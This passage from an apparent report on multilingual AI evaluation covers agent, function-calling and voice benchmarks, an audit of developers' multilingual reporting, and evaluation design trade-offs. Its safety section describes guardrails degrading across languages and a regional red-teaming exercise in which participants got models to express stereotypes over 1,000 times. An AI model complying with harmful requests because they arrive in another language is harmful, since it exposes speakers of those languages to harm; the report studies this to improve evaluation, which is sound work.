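XTREME-UP was an earlier attempt to test tasks that people want to do in under-represented languages. It covers 88 of these languages and nine kinds of task, including recognising speech, reading scanned books, completing a word as someone types and answering questions. Ruder and colleagues dropped XTREME's zero-shot rule and let models train on as many examples in a language as a person could label in eight hours, since a developer who wants a working product would label some data. The average score covers only the under-represented languages, so good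 English results cannot raise it. Coverage varies by task, though. Speech recognition includes 77 of these languages, but the scanned-book task includes only seven and question answering within a single language only six. The speech task also uses recordings of FLORES sentences, which were translated from English.

By 2026, models were often given longer tasks, in which they act as agents that look things up, call other programs and talk to customers. Small differences between languages compound over many steps. If a model gets each step right 98% of the time in English and 95% of the time in Swahili, a test of single steps shows a gap of 3 points. On tasks with ten such steps, all of which must succeed, it would complete about 82% in English and 60% in Swahili.

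Models already show large gaps between languages in function calling, where a model turns a request into a correctly formed instruction for another program. In *MASSIVE-Agents*, Kulkarni, Mazzia and colleagues tested 21 models in 52 languages. The best model, Amazon's Nova Premier, averaged 34.05%, with 57.37% in English and 6.81% in Amharic. *MAPS* translates 805 agent tasks into eleven languages and reports that agents perform worse and are less secure outside English.

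*EVA-Bench* (Bogavelli, Gauthier Melançon and colleagues, 2026) uses simulated spoken conversations to test agents that complete tasks by talking. The software company ServiceNow announced a version in nine languages on 2 December 2026 (Bogavelli, *EVA-Bench Goes Multilingual*, 2026). It adapts 213 business scenarios to each language while keeping the tasks and company rules the same. According to an AI-written summary, Le Fil IA's *EVA-Bench devient multilingue* (2026), the accuracy of six systems was on average 17 points lower outside English, with gaps of 6 points in German, 26 in Korean and 35 in Japanese.

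English results also predicted the ranking poorly. Cartesia's system fell from 86% in English to 32% in Japanese, and ElevenLabs' system fell from 79% to 26%. A version of Google's Gemini 3.8 Live scored 50% in Japanese. A company choosing a system for Japan by its English score could easily have picked the wrong one.

No system succeeded in all nine languages on more than 12% of the scenarios, and Cartesia's did so on 7%. This measure is harsher than it sounds, because a system that succeeded 80% of the time in each language, with independent failures, would pass all nine only 13% of the time. Repeating each scenario nine times in English would provide a fairer comparison, since some of the failures would occur even without a change of language.

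Performance gaps between languages may also come partly from the test. A simulated caller who speaks unnatural Japanese would make the task harder. Mistranslated tasks had this effect in *OmnilingualGAIA2*, where they explained about a third of the gap. *τ-Multilingual* (2026), which tests voice agents in six languages, addresses this by having native speakers write the simulated callers. People also validated its scoring of how natural the agents' language is and how faithful their speech is.

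Adapting a task to a place, rather than just translating it, takes local work, so such tests tend to be small. *Ticket-Bench* (Almeida, Santos and colleagues, 2025) adapts the task of buying football tickets to users of six languages. The task is realistic, but all six are Germanic or Romance languages with plenty of text, so the results give little evidence about other kinds of language.

### What developers report

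Uppadhyay and colleagues also checked the technical reports, model cards and blog posts for 23 models released between 2024 and 2026. Eight of the releases (35%) reported no multilingual dataset. The datasets developers cited most, INCLUDE, FLORES-200 and MGSM, each appeared in only four releases. Readers can therefore rarely use developers' documentation to compare models on the same test.

The audit scores each release out of five, with one point each for disclosing the languages in the training data, reporting a multilingual test, listing the languages tested, naming a method for detecting contamination, and publishing the results of that method. The 15 models with downloadable weights averaged 2.47 points, and the eight closed models averaged 0.75. Twenty of the 23 releases (87%) contained no contamination analysis. The true number may be higher, because the method the audit lists for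 Google's Gemma reweights data by quality and does not test for contamination. The scores cover only what developers publish, and some may test more than they report.

Four of the 23 releases reported safety tests in several languages: Tiny Aya and Command A from Cohere, and Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 from Anthropic. The other 19 reported safety tests only in English or not at all. Good reasoning scores in Hindi can't replace safety tests in Hindi, because a model may process a dangerous Hindi request correctly and still be more likely to comply than it would be in English.

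Safety results, usually measured as the share of harmful requests that get a harmful answer, need the same care as other scores. *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (Koyejo, 2026) analyzes 1.9 million responses from 61 model configurations in ten languages. Its statistical model separates a configuration's general robustness from how hard a request is to resist, how hard the language is to process, and any extra weakness to that request in that language. It found that 22 configurations were more vulnerable in English than in low-resource languages, contrary to the usual expectation. Native speakers confirmed that severe mistranslations lay behind some of the most extreme results, so translation errors can account for part of an apparent safety gap.

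Translated requests also miss harms that depend on local culture. The Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026) describes an exercise organised by Singapore's media and technology regulator. More than 350 people from nine Asian countries tried to get models to express stereotypes in regional languages, and they succeeded more than 1,000 times.

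Uppadhyay and colleagues recommend a standard evaluation card that lists the datasets used in each language and accounts for contamination. Given the problems with existing scores, a useful report would contain at least:

- the claim, the list of languages it covers, and how the developer chose the ones it tested;
- the score, number of questions and margin of error in every language, with the prompt and scoring rules;
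- where the questions came from, and who checked them and the scoring;
- averages by language family or another stated grouping, and the weakest languages after a second round of questions;
- English scores on the parallel questions, with a measure of transfer such as HAT if the developer makes claims about transfer;
- results on private questions, and any search for leaks that includes translations;
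- safety results by language.

A hypothetical summary might read: "The model averaged 80% accuracy (95% interval 77% to 83%) across 120 languages drawn at random from a published list of 1,000. In the 12 languages where it scored lowest, it averaged 51% on new questions." A reader could check whether Wolof is on the list and, if it was listed but not sampled, use these results to estimate the model's accuracy in it.

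### Breadth against local validity

In the audit, the datasets that cover the most languages contain the most translation and the least local culture, while those with the best local grounding cover few languages. Uppadhyay and colleagues regard this tension as unavoidable because testing many languages requires standard questions and procedures, while local validity requires people to decide what matters in each place. They want communities to help define the tasks and marking rules, rather than only translate or approve them, and accept that this will make the results less uniform.

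The setup time for each language makes the tension worse. If finding and training people takes 40 hours per language and each question takes another 3 minutes, the plan with 12 languages and 1,000 questions each takes 1,080 hours, while the plan with 120 languages and 100 questions each takes 5,400. In 1,080 hours, the team could also test 20 languages with 280 questions each, which would reduce the standard error of the average from 4.3 to 3.4 points. A developer with a small budget may therefore have to choose between a rough idea of many languages and a good measurement of a few.

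A simple parallel test in many randomly chosen languages should usually be better evidence for a claim about languages in general than an excellent test in five. Its questions should stay close to what it can measure, such as reading or following instructions, because translating an exam into more languages doesn't make it a test of local knowledge. Local validity matters more when the results will inform a decision about a particular use. A clinic in Senegal that wants to offer advice in Wolof would learn more from 300 questions that its own nurses wrote and marked than from an average score over 120 languages.
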